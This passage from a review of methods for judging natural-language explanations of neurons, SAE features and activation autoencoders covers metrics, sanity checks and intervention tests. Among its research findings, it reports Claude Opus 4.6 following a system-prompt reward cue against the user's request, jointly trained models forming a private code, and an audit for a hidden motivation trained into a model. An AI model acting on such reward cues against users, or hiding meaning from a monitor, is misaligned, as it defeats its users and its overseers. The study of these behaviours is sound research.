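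But the explanations also contained many false claims about the input, which the team calls confabulations. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation cited a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about its details (64% against 24% for the NLA of Claude Opus 4.6). The overall rate of false claims changed little during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading explanations for recurring themes and confirming any conclusion with other methods. They acknowledge that these results cover only claims about the input, and claims about what the model is thinking are harder to check.

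### Identifying a state without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the problem is the test itself. To rebuild a vector, the reconstructor needs text that identifies the vector, but the text doesn't have to explain what the vector does. Suppose an explanation claims that a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the vector. If so, deleting the second claim, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might hardly change the score. When the second claim does affect the score, it gets credit for moving the estimate closer to the vector, whether or not it is true.

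Experiments support much of this. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way and another that started from summaries Claude had deliberately made false. The two reached almost the same FVE, 0.70 and 0.68. After reinforcement learning, only 7.6% of the first NLA's claims were true of the text, down from 21% before, and only 0.7% of the second NLA's claims were true. (Zhang and Turner call true claims "plausible", but Jacovi and Goldberg use the word differently.) The model was small and had little training data, and even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for much of the reconstruction. That would fit the objection, since a few correct words would identify the vector and the rest could be invented.

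In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced individual claims in explanations with false alternatives. This made the reconstruction noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims, which probably underestimates how many claims matter, because the method is not very sensitive. In small artificial settings where the full content of every activation was known, Dingeto also found false wording that the reconstruction depended on. A separately trained reconstructor mostly could not use this wording, so the two models trained together had developed a private code. The paraphrase test might miss such a code, since a good paraphrase preserves false statements along with true ones.

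Explanations can also become less true as they become more useful. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Anthropic had found that the rate of false claims stayed flat. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of claims, yet a language model that read only the explanation could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. Some unsupported claims may still be true of the model, because they may reflect something it inferred. Lek and colleagues reduced the problem with a different reward, which accounts for the whole range of vectors that fit a text. For Gemma-3-12B, 61% of claims were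 unsupported or contradicted with this reward, compared with 78% with the usual one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence on the other side. When they deleted individual claims, losing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than losing a false one, although the effect was noisy. Among false claims, those related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score rewards closeness to the right vector rather than truth. But the same pattern would appear if truth came in degrees, because naming the wrong chronicle of the right dynasty is less wrong than naming a baseball team. The deletion test can't show which interpretation is right, and it included no claims about what the model was thinking.

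### The reply from steering

The best reply comes from experiments in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the model's behaviour by editing an explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's explanation suggested that the model planned to rhyme this with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit references to mouse references, rebuilt a vector from each version of the text, and added the difference between them to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house".

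Adding a mouse-like vector might simply make the word "mouse" more likely, but the second experiment is harder to dismiss in this way. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and applied the difference in the same way. Odd answers became much more common, and the increase was larger than with a random vector, although the edit contained no instruction to choose odd numbers. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

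These experiments show that the words of an explanation can pick out something that affects the output. Šekrst and Geld accept this but reply that the state might be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and that each would respond to the edit in the same way. They also point out that the evidence came from the steering, not the reconstruction score. For NLAs as a whole, this second point seems right to me only in a limited sense, because the score helped produce text worth testing, though a high score still can't replace the test.

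Steering can test a claim only if the claim implies some change in behaviour, and NLA texts rarely state one. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Neither NLA explanations nor SAE features improved its predictions for either of the two models they studied. The NLA text explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the original NLA paper. Their test excludes tools that intervene on the model, and some of the effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

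NLAs did better in an earlier test by Anthropic, in which an automated auditor had to find a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. The auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this task is easier because the hidden motivation can show up in the explanation as a topic that appears nowhere in the prompt, and the auditor only has to notice it. To predict the effect of an edit, the reader has to know what the state does.

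Šekrst and Geld recommend reporting the words that identify a state separately from the words that describe what it does, and marking the descriptions as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them. The same separation would help with single neurons. Suppose an explanation reads "words like 'sorry', which the model uses to soften bad news". A scorer can predict the neuron's activations from the first half alone, so a high simulation score supports that half but doesn't test the claim about softening bad news.

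## Accuracy as agreement with the neuron's activations

The half of that explanation about words like "sorry" predicts that the neuron fires on texts containing such words and on no others. Researchers measure the accuracy of this prediction by comparing it with the neuron's recorded activations. They have done this in many different ways, so their results are hard to compare. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen et al.) showed that the tests in 19 studies are all versions of one calculation.

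### Two lists and a metric

The calculation starts from two lists of equal length. The activation vector, a, holds the unit's activation on each input in the probing dataset. The concept vector, c, holds a number from 0 to 1 for how well each input fits the explanation. A metric M then turns the two lists into a single score:

score = M(a, c)

Running the network gives the first list, the neuron's activations. The second list, which records how well each input fits the explanation, takes more work to produce. It can come from labels already attached to the dataset, from paid raters or from a scorer's predictions. Researchers can also generate new inputs to fit the explanation. An input may be a whole passage, a token or a pixel. The dataset shouldn't include the examples the explainer worked from, because an explanation could then score well just by fitting those.

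Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the first three, so a = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). For the explanation "dog", c = (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and for "animal" it is six ones. Three simple metrics compare the lists:

recall = (inputs that fit and make the neuron fire) / (inputs that make it fire)

precision = (inputs that fit and make the neuron fire) / (inputs that fit)

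intersection over union (IoU) = (inputs that do both) / (inputs that do at least one)

The neuron fires on three pictures, and two of them show dogs, so the recall of "dog" is 2/3. Both dog pictures make the neuron fire, so precision is 1. Three pictures show a dog or make the neuron fire, and two do both, so IoU is 2/3.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
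| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is the same for "pet" and "animal", because the broader explanation still covers every input on which the neuron fires. Precision is perfect even for "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Only IoU is higher for "pet" than for any other explanation.

Perhaps the most common test with human raters is to show them the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the explanation fits. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall, so explanations as broad as "animal" or "picture" would pass perfectly. Some researchers treat the neuron as a detector for the concept, which swaps the definitions of precision and recall. Yan and colleagues do this, so what they call recall is what this report calls precision.

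Correlation, the metric used for the simulation score, doesn't require a threshold for firing. For the six pictures it gives 0.71 for "dog", 0.45 for "cat" and 1 for "pet". For "animal" it is undefined, because every picture shows an animal and so the concept vector doesn't vary. Adding one picture of a car, on which the neuron is inactive, is enough to give "animal" a score of 0.35.

### Deleting labels and adding random ones

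A good metric should give its highest score to the correct explanation and a lower one to anything broader or narrower. Oikarinen and colleagues test this with two sanity checks, both of which start from the best available concept vector for a neuron. The missing labels test randomly deletes about half of the vector's positive labels, to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until the number of positive labels roughly doubles, to imitate one that is too broad. To pass a test, a metric's score must fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons.

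They tested 18 metrics on real units from image and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. The table gives some of the results for real units, as the share whose score fell.

| Metric | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy (share of inputs on which the lists agree) | 24% | 70% |
| AUC (chance that a firing input fits better than a silent one) | 95% | 59% |
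| IoU | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
| Correlation on strongest and random inputs | 88% | 60% |

Five metrics passed every test: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and AUPRC. Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting the averages. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so F1 and IoU always rank explanations in the same order. AUPRC summarises precision across all levels of recall, as the cut-off for counting an input as fitting the explanation varies.

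Most of the failures occur because neurons fire rarely. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 passages out of a million and has a perfect explanation. Doubling the labels adds 100 passages that are marked as fitting the explanation but don't make the neuron fire. Precision and IoU drop from 1 to 0.5, and correlation drops to 0.71. Accuracy drops only to 0.9999, which is too small a change to count, because the neuron and the explanation still agree on the other 999,900 passages. An explanation that fits no text would also score 0.9999. AUC barely changes either, since few of the passages where the neuron doesn't fire are labeled. For simulated neurons that fired on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall passed the extra labels test. But training pushes SAE features to fire rarely, so the failing metrics are weakest on the units that researchers now explain most often.

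The last row of the table shows correlation on a mixture of very strong and random excerpts, which Bills and colleagues used to save money. Oikarinen and colleagues built the mixture from 25 inputs in the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. Correlation passes both tests on ordinary data but fails the extra labels test on this mixture, because with so many strong activations in the sample it behaves much like recall.

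Real mistakes usually involve related concepts rather than random labels, but the extra labels test gave almost the same results when real broader categories replaced the random additions. The two checks also correspond to familiar errors. An explanation is too narrow if it mentions only one of the things a polysemantic neuron responds to, while "bird" is too broad for a neuron that fires only on flying birds.

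A good metric must pass the checks, but Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing is not sufficient. Cosine similarity passes, but adding a constant to every activation changes its value. Correlation did best in their separate comparison on neurons with known functions, but it may not be right for every purpose, and metrics that pass can rank the same explanations differently. In the earlier example of the sentence about the violin and the drum, correlation was higher for "string instruments" than for "musical instruments". IoU with a firing threshold of zero reverses the order, with 0.33 for "string instruments" and 0.67 for "musical instruments". Which explanation is more accurate depends on how much weak activations matter, which the sanity checks don't determine.

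### An audit of the best-scoring explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang and colleagues showed how much the choice of test can matter. They took GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL and drew 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 that, by their count, had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each explanation, they measured precision on sentences containing words that fit the explanation, and recall on sentences containing strings on which the neuron had fired in a large corpus.

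Average precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50 and F1 was 0.56. The neurons didn't fire on about a third of the strings that fit their explanations, and half of the strings on which they did fire didn't fit. One neuron with the explanation "color-related words" fired on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta", and also fired in a sentence about a woman opening a bakery. The explanations did contain real information about their neurons, since explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero. The threshold wasn't the main problem, because in effect learning a suitable one for each neuron raised average F1 only to 0.60.

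F1 had a correlation of about −0.1 with the original simulation score. This is limited evidence against the simulation score, because every explanation in the audit had scored between 0.8 and 1, and even a useful score may predict little within so narrow a range. Still, among these high-scoring explanations, a higher score was not a reason to trust an explanation more.

The audit covered one explainer and one model, both old by now, so its error rates are a poor guide to explanations written today. More lasting is the reason Huang and colleagues gave for the high scores. They imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". Its simulation score comes from ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five at random. The five strong ones all contain "2000", which fits the explanation, so they can't expose the mistake. Only a random excerpt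 that happens to contain "2001" can. If a share q of all excerpts contains "2001", the chance of drawing at least one is

1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

If q is one in 1,000, this probability is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the explanation can get a perfect score even though it is wrong about one of the two years it mentions. It would take about 3,000 random excerpts to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one with "2001".

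Larger random samples are therefore an expensive remedy, and Yan and colleagues calculated how expensive. Their bound for precision has the same form as the one for overall agreement, but only the m inputs that fit the explanation count. For a single explanation, with δ again the accepted risk of error, measured precision differs from true precision by no more than

√(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

Suppose one passage in 1,000 fits and the dataset has 10,000 passages. Then m is about 10 and, with δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.43, so if the measured precision is 0.6, the true precision could be anywhere from 0.17 to 1. The bound for accuracy is only 0.014 because it uses all 10,000 passages. Accuracy is therefore the easiest metric to measure with little error, but it fails both sanity checks.

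### Looking for counterexamples

Looking for texts that are likely to expose a mistake takes less work. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) tests each explanation on 20 passages that make the feature fire, 10 on which its activation is zero, and 10 near misses, on which its activation peaks below the threshold. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also includes passages on which the feature doesn't fire but another feature with a similar decoder direction does. For the neuron that fires on "2000", a passage about 2001 would be a good near miss.

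Researchers can also have a model write new text to fit the explanation and check whether the unit fires. *SAEExplainer* describes a feature that Neuronpedia explains as instructions for web development. Texts written from this explanation never activated the feature, which responds to a much narrower subject, the programming language Dart. Another feature had the explanation "third-person singular verbs", but the word "Hates" in film titles triggers it. These tests measure precision, so they can't expose an explanation that is too narrow. They also tend to treat all text from other sources as not fitting the explanation, though some of it does. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend combining generated text with a test of recall on existing text, as Huang and colleagues did.

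People write over-broad explanations too. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalysed a collection of SAE features that researchers had labelled by hand, usually in three words or fewer. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 different features, 14% of the collection. According to notes beside the labels, some of these features fire in algebra and others in scientific text, so the annotators evidently knew more than the labels convey. Scoring each feature separately wouldn't reveal that so many share the same label.

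Even when a phrase fits all of a feature's examples, the feature may not fire on new text of the same kind. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this without using any explanation. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 excerpts on which a feature fires, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many made the feature fire. This share is, in effect, the precision of an ideal explanation. Among 1,347 features of Gemma 2 2B that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automatic test of interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. The failures were not because the generated texts were poor matches, since raters who didn't know where each text came from judged 79% of the unsuccessful ones indistinguishable from the feature's own examples, compared with 83% for genuine examples.

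About 94% of these high-scoring features fired on more than half of their new texts, a much better result than in the audit of GPT-2 XL. But Tian and colleagues had first excluded about four fifths of the features they sampled, because those features fired too rarely or stopped firing when the researchers shortened the excerpts. They note that this may favour simpler features.

If a neuron doesn't fire where its explanation predicts, the explanation is wrong, because the neuron is part of the model. When an SAE feature doesn't fire where predicted, the fault may lie with the feature instead, because it is the product of a second network and can have gaps that the model's own concept lacks. For example, a feature for mathematics may not fire on algebra because a separate algebra feature fires instead. "Mathematics except algebra" would then be an accurate explanation of the feature, though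 probably not of anything the model itself distinguishes.

### People as predictors

People can also replace the scorer, but they are slow. For *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 participants began a study in which they explained two units of an image model and predicted the units' activations on further images. The two units took them 25 minutes on average.

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure correlation over a whole dataset of images, whereas earlier studies had mostly asked people about the strongest activations. Having three people rate every image would have cost about $600 per explanation. They instead had people rate 90 images, mostly ones with high activations for which a cheap image model also predicted the concept. They weighted each image by p/q, where p is its chance of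 selection in a uniform random sample and q is its chance under their method. The weights correct for choosing so many strong activations, a correction that the mixture of strong and random excerpts lacks. With a better way of combining the ratings, the cost fell to 72 cents per explanation.

They used this method on 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs from two image models and five ways of writing explanations. The average correlation for each way was between 0.12 and 0.19.

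Part of the reason may be that raters make mistakes. In a preliminary study, they were wrong about 13% of the time. Suppose a concept is present in 100 of 10,000 images. A rater with that error rate would correctly mark 87 images and wrongly mark 1,287, and the marks would correlate with the truth at only 0.21. The researchers accounted for the error rate when they combined ratings, but they still suspected that noise had lowered the scores. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because an image model that replaced the raters gave averages of only 0.10 to 0.30 for the same five methods. Most of these explanations evidently describe a small part of what the neurons do. The best method was the only one designed to fit the full range of activations. Two methods built on large language models did no better than simpler ones, probably because they concentrate on the strongest activations and produce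 explanations that are too specific.

The results in *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, November 2026) look far more encouraging. Bouchacourt and Brison trained SAEs on representations of medical texts and had a language model explain the features. Five medical experts then read explanations and passages and rated, on a four-point scale, whether each feature would fire. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the features' actual activations. The experts were right about 27 of 30 passages and never predicted that a feature would fire when it didn't.

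The difference from the image study is largely due to the study's design. The 30 features came from the 60 with the best scores, and there were only 30 passages, an average of one per feature. The result therefore shows that experts can use good explanations to make predictions, but not how accurate any one explanation is. Half of the passages made the feature fire, whereas in the main SAE at most 64 of 3,072 features are active on a text, so the average feature fires on about 2% of texts.

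Even a low rate of false alarms produces many errors when most texts don't make the feature fire. The experts recognised 12 of the 15 passages that did. Suppose they would also wrongly predict firing on 5% of the passages that didn't. They could easily have that error rate and still make no such mistake in 15 attempts. In 10,000 ordinary texts, 200 of which make the feature fire, they would correctly predict about 160 firings and wrongly predict 490. Precision would be 0.25, despite the excellent result on the balanced test.

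### One unit, several corpora

Every test so far assumes a fixed collection of inputs. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that a neuron can appear to respond to different things in different collections. BERT, a language model from Google, represents a sentence as a list of 768 numbers, and the paper treats each number as a neuron. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated it most described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they were about people taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. An explanation based on only one of these corpora would have seemed clear but would not have fit the others.

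Neuron 221 wasn't unusual. Two annotators looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences from four corpora, without knowing which lists were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists of sentences that activated a neuron most strongly, compared with 14% of random lists. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the corpora. Random directions, which combine many neurons in arbitrary proportions, produced patterns just as often as neurons did. A clear pattern among the strongest activations is therefore weak evidence that a neuron stands for anything in particular.

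Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT represents sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar lists of numbers, and the lists for each corpus occupy their own region of the space of possible lists. Within a region, the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close neighbours, so they resemble each other whatever the direction means. The annotators also contributed, since some saw patterns much more readily than others.

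The neurons still carried some meaning. Within a single corpus, 23–30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% showed a steady trend in all four corpora. These pairs are better candidates for an explanation that holds generally. The researchers advise testing every explanation on several datasets.

Yan and colleagues measure stability by sampling repeatedly from one corpus, which doesn't test an explanation on text from outside that corpus. The explanation "questions about songs" might score highest on every sample of Quora questions. A better metric, such as correlation over all the Quora questions, might show that the explanation covers only the strongest activations, but no metric can account for sentences outside the corpus.

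The same dependence appears in a milder form in the study of medical texts. When Bouchacourt and Brison replaced the experts with a language model, its predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with firing on new texts from the corpus used to produce the explanations. On five other medical corpora, the correlation was between 0.23 and 0.33. Bouchacourt and Brison reasonably take these results as evidence that the explanations partly transfer, but a reader who knew only the first figure would expect too much of the explanations on other corpora. The corpus can even determine whether a feature gets a score, since *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) tests a feature only if its activation passes a threshold somewhere in the evaluation corpus.

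Suppose the string-instrument neuron also fires on "bow tie". In concert reviews, 98 of every 100 firings might be on instruments, so the recall of "string instruments" would be 0.98. In fashion magazines, the same explanation of the same neuron might have a recall of 0.04, and both figures would be correct. Averaging over "all text" would still require someone to decide how much weight to give reviews and magazines. "String instruments" therefore has no single accuracy, because the dataset and the metric, with its threshold if it needs one, define what accuracy means. Once researchers have fixed them, the score is a fact about the neuron and the explanation, and some explanations will do badly under any sensible choice.

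## Accuracy about the neuron's effect on the network

All of these scores come from observing a neuron, so they would be the same even if the neuron had no effect on the rest of the network. Suppose a neuron fires on every four-digit year and on nothing else, so "years" describes its input perfectly. Whenever it fires, it adds its activation to one number in the running list and subtracts the same amount from another. Suppose also that later layers use only the sum of those two numbers. An activation of 5 changes that sum by 5 − 5 = 0, and any other activation cancels in the same way. Anyone who records the neuron can tell whether a text contains a year, but the network would produce the same output without it. It would therefore be false to say that the neuron helps the network handle years, even though the explanation of its input is true.

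Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, distinguished information that neurons encode from information that the model uses. Researchers had commonly trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to read a linguistic property from a model's activations, and then ranked neurons by their relevance to the probe. But a probe could learn to rely on the years neuron even though the network doesn't. To find out what the network uses, researchers have to change the neuron's activation and see how the output changes.

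### Copying an activation from one run into another

Huang and colleagues did this in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* with an interchange intervention, which copies a unit's activation from one run of a model into another. They illustrated it with the prompt "The year after 2023 is". The activations in this table are invented.

| Run | Prompt | Neuron's activation | Output |
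|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The year after 2000 is | 1.8 | 2001 |
| Base | The year after 2023 is | 4.1 | 2024 |
| Intervention | The year after 2023 is | 1.8, copied from the source | 2001 if the neuron carries the year |

The researcher runs the model on the source prompt and stores the neuron's activation at the year. The researcher then runs the model on the base prompt, overwrites the neuron's activation at the same position with the stored value, and lets the later layers run as usual. Everything else in this run still comes from the base prompt, where the year is 2023. If the output is now "2001", the neuron carried the year to whatever part of the network works out the answer. If it is still "2024", or some other token, the neuron doesn't carry the year in this task.

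Write b for the base prompt, s for the source prompt and z for the unit's activation on s. The causal claim is then:

for every b and s, output(b, with the unit set to z) = output(s)

The share of prompt pairs for which this holds is the interchange intervention accuracy.

This test is demanding because a single activation value has to represent the whole year, and copying it has to change the model's answer. Suppose the model gives "2024" a score of 12 and "2001" a score of 6, and copying the activation changes the scores to 10 and 8. The gap has shrunk from 6 to 2, but the model still outputs "2024", so the pair counts as a failure.

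### What the neurons in GPT-2 XL did

Huang and colleagues grouped GPT-4's explanations into six concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together covered about 80,000 neurons. For each concept, they chose two tasks that GPT-2 XL could already solve. One location task was to complete "The capital of Canada is", and one number task was to convert miles into kilometres. Each task had 256 pairs of prompts.

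They replaced the activations of groups of neurons, ranging from 1% of those under test to all of them. They either chose the neurons at random, picked those with the highest-scoring GPT-4 explanations for the concept, or picked those whose activations in the test prompts were high on examples of the concept and low elsewhere.

Neurons chosen by activation did far better than the other two groups. Neurons chosen by GPT-4's explanations did about as well as random ones on most tasks. The exception was numbers, where they did better than random neurons but far worse than those chosen by activation. Someone who used the explanations to decide which neurons to edit would therefore usually have done no better than by picking at random.

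The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4, because the neurons chosen by activation were picked using the test prompts, while GPT-4 wrote its explanations from other text. The explanations also help only in choosing among neurons whose explanations mention the concept. For plural nouns, only 0.1% of neurons had such explanations, so even the smallest group had to consist mostly of neurons whose explanations didn't mention plural nouns.

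Even the best-scoring explanations had done poorly in the observational audit, so many of these explanations were probably wrong about the inputs too. The result is therefore not a clean case of true input claims with false causal claims. Choosing neurons by activation succeeded. This suggests that neurons that reliably follow a concept often help carry it, at least as a group, but GPT-4's explanations were a poor guide to which neurons those were.

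Huang and colleagues found no task in which replacing one neuron was enough to change the model's answer in the expected way. In the first layer, it took 1,280 neurons, the 20% that followed the concept most closely, to account for 80% of the effect. In middle and later layers, they saw an effect only when they replaced neurons in several consecutive layers. They concluded that individual neurons are probably not the best unit for studying causal effects.

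An explanation of a single neuron can still be true, because a neuron can contribute a small part of a concept and a sentence could describe that part accurately. But the explanation "numbers" would be the same whether the neuron represents a number alone or along with a thousand others. Arora and colleagues found that about a hundred neurons can control subject–verb agreement, which suggests that the groups can be much smaller, though they still contain many neurons.

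### Turning a unit up

More recent tests ask for less than a flipped answer. They raise a unit's activation while the model writes, which researchers call steering, and check whether the text moves towards the explanation. In the intervention scoring of Paulo and colleagues, a scorer reads text that the model wrote with and without the change, and the score measures how much more probable the explanation becomes:

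S = average of [log p(explanation | changed text) − log p(explanation | unchanged text)]

If the scorer gives "words about reputation" a probability of 1 in 1,000 after ordinary text and 1 in 100 after the changed text, the difference in log probability is ln 10, or about 2.3.

A strong enough change to a unit can make the model repeat a single word, which makes the effect of almost any unit easy to explain. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare units only when the changes are equally strong. They measure strength by the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the change, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

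They tested features from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. One of them made the model write words associated with reputation, though its activating texts had no simple description and its detection score was only 0.6. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, which means that features whose inputs are hard to describe can have effects that are easy to describe. The correlation doesn't mean that the same sentence was true of a feature's effects and false of its inputs, because each feature had separate explanations for the two.

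Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the same explanation against both a feature's inputs and its effect on the output. For the output test, they raised the activation of the feature and of two random features, producing three sets of text, and a language model had to pick the set that matched the explanation. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. For one group of Gemma-2 features, explanations written from activating texts succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 57% for explanations written from the tokens that the feature promotes. On the input test, the explanations written from activating texts did better. Explanations that drew on both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests, so part of the problem is that most explainers are never given evidence of a unit's effects.

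### Four ways to go wrong

A single score doesn't show what is wrong with a bad explanation, so *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four measures. Three concern the inputs, and the fourth, called faithfulness, concerns the output.

| Measure | What it tests | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | whether new text written to fit the explanation activates the unit more than ordinary text | the explanation is too imprecise, or wrong |
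| Responsiveness | whether existing text that fits activates the unit more than text that doesn't | the concept doesn't go with stronger activation |
| Purity | whether strong activations occur only on text that fits | the unit also fires on other things |
| Faithfulness | whether changing the unit brings the concept into the model's text | the unit doesn't promote the concept |

One feature fired on the expression "under someone's belt", but its explanation was "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because its strongest examples contained the word "belt". Clarity was low because most new sentences about belts didn't use the idiom. Another feature reacted strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowered its clarity and purity.

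For faithfulness, Puri and colleagues have the model continue random texts with the unit at several settings, and a language model judges which continuations contain the concept. With R₀ the share that do when the unit is at zero, and R_max the highest share at any setting,

faithfulness = (R_max − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

or zero if no setting increases the share. If 5% of continuations contain the concept at zero and 24% do at the best setting, the score is 0.19 / 0.95 = 0.2.

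In Gemma-2-2B, neurons averaged about 0.01 and SAE features about 0.17. Some of this large difference may come from how strongly Puri and colleagues changed each kind of unit. They multiplied a neuron's existing activation by various factors, which does little on a random text where the activation is close to zero. For an SAE feature, they instead started from the highest activation they had seen anywhere.

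Explanations based on the tokens that SAE features promote had the highest faithfulness (0.29, against 0.21 for explanations based on activating texts) but lower clarity (0.38 against 0.57). Puri and colleagues acknowledge that the faithfulness measure works poorly for units that suppress a concept, and that they didn't check whether the changed text still made sense. The settings also include negative factors, and the formula keeps whichever setting works best, so a neuron that brings out a concept only when its activation is reversed can score as well as one that promotes it.

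### Reading effects from the weights

Researchers can also predict a unit's effects from its weights before changing anything. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) do this for SAE features. They compare a feature's encoder weights, which determine when it fires, with the parts of the model those weights connect to, and do the same for its decoder direction.

Multiplying the encoder weights by the list of numbers with which the model first represents each token gives a score for how much that token should activate the feature. Liu and Deng use the feature's decoder direction to find the tokens it promotes, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues do. The remaining two projections concern attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. An attention head matches a query from one token against keys from that token and earlier ones, and takes most of its information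 from the best matches. For these projections, Liu and Deng calculate how much a feature would change each head's queries and keys in the next layer.

They then looked for features that belong to a coherent set of tokens. The ten highest-scoring tokens had to be similar in spelling and in the model's representation, and the scores had to be concentrated on a few tokens. When features were scored by the output projection, 24.0% passed in Gemma-2-2B, 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B and 20.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. These shares depend heavily on the thresholds, and Gemma-2-2B's ranged from 50% with looser ones to 10% with stricter ones. The pattern across layers was much more stable. In Llama, the share by output tokens rose from almost nothing in the first layers to over half in the last, while the share by input tokens was high in the early layers and then fell.

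To test the output projection, Liu and Deng ablated features, which means setting their activations to zero. Ablating a feature with activation z and decoder direction d subtracts z × d from the running list. Liu and Deng measured how much this changed the score, or logit, of the token that the feature should affect most. They compared this change with the effect of ablating another feature from the same layer that fired at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length, but had no coherent set of tokens.

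Across 16 combinations of model and layer, the median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for the features with coherent tokens, and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the matched features. The features with coherent tokens had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs. A drop of 0.8 in a token's logit divides its probability relative to an unaffected token by 2.2, and a drop of 7.1 divides it by about 1,200.

These are large effects, but Liu and Deng measured them on the text that activated each feature most strongly, so typical effects are probably smaller. They also reported the size of each change without its sign, so their results don't show how often the token's score went down as predicted. Ablation tests only what a feature writes, so it provides no evidence about the projection for input tokens.

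Some of the other features strongly affect attention, which may matter more for explanations. When Liu and Deng ablated features they had selected from the weights for their queries, attention changed at least 43 times as much, by the median ratio, as when they ablated matched features. Such a feature could direct information from one token to another without promoting any particular word. An explanation that names a topic would then miss the feature's main effect, even if the topic fitted the activating texts well.

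### Showing the effect as a picture

Features of image models raise the same problem, because several visual properties often appear together. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) change one SAE feature and use a second model to turn the altered activations back into an image. One feature fired on birds with pale tail feathers, but its examples were also alike in how the tail was held, how visible it was and whether the bird was flying. Raising the feature made the tail whiter, which suggested that colour was the relevant property.

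They tested such evidence by having GPT-5.6 Terra guess which of two similar photographs activated a feature more. With only a text explanation, it was right 59–74% of the time, depending on the dataset and image model (chance is 50%). Adding example images with high and low activations raised this to 68–77%. Adding the altered images as well raised accuracy further in seven of eight settings, by less than two percentage points each time. This test again measures how well a feature's response to inputs can be predicted, so the study shows that changing a feature can help people or models work out when it fires.

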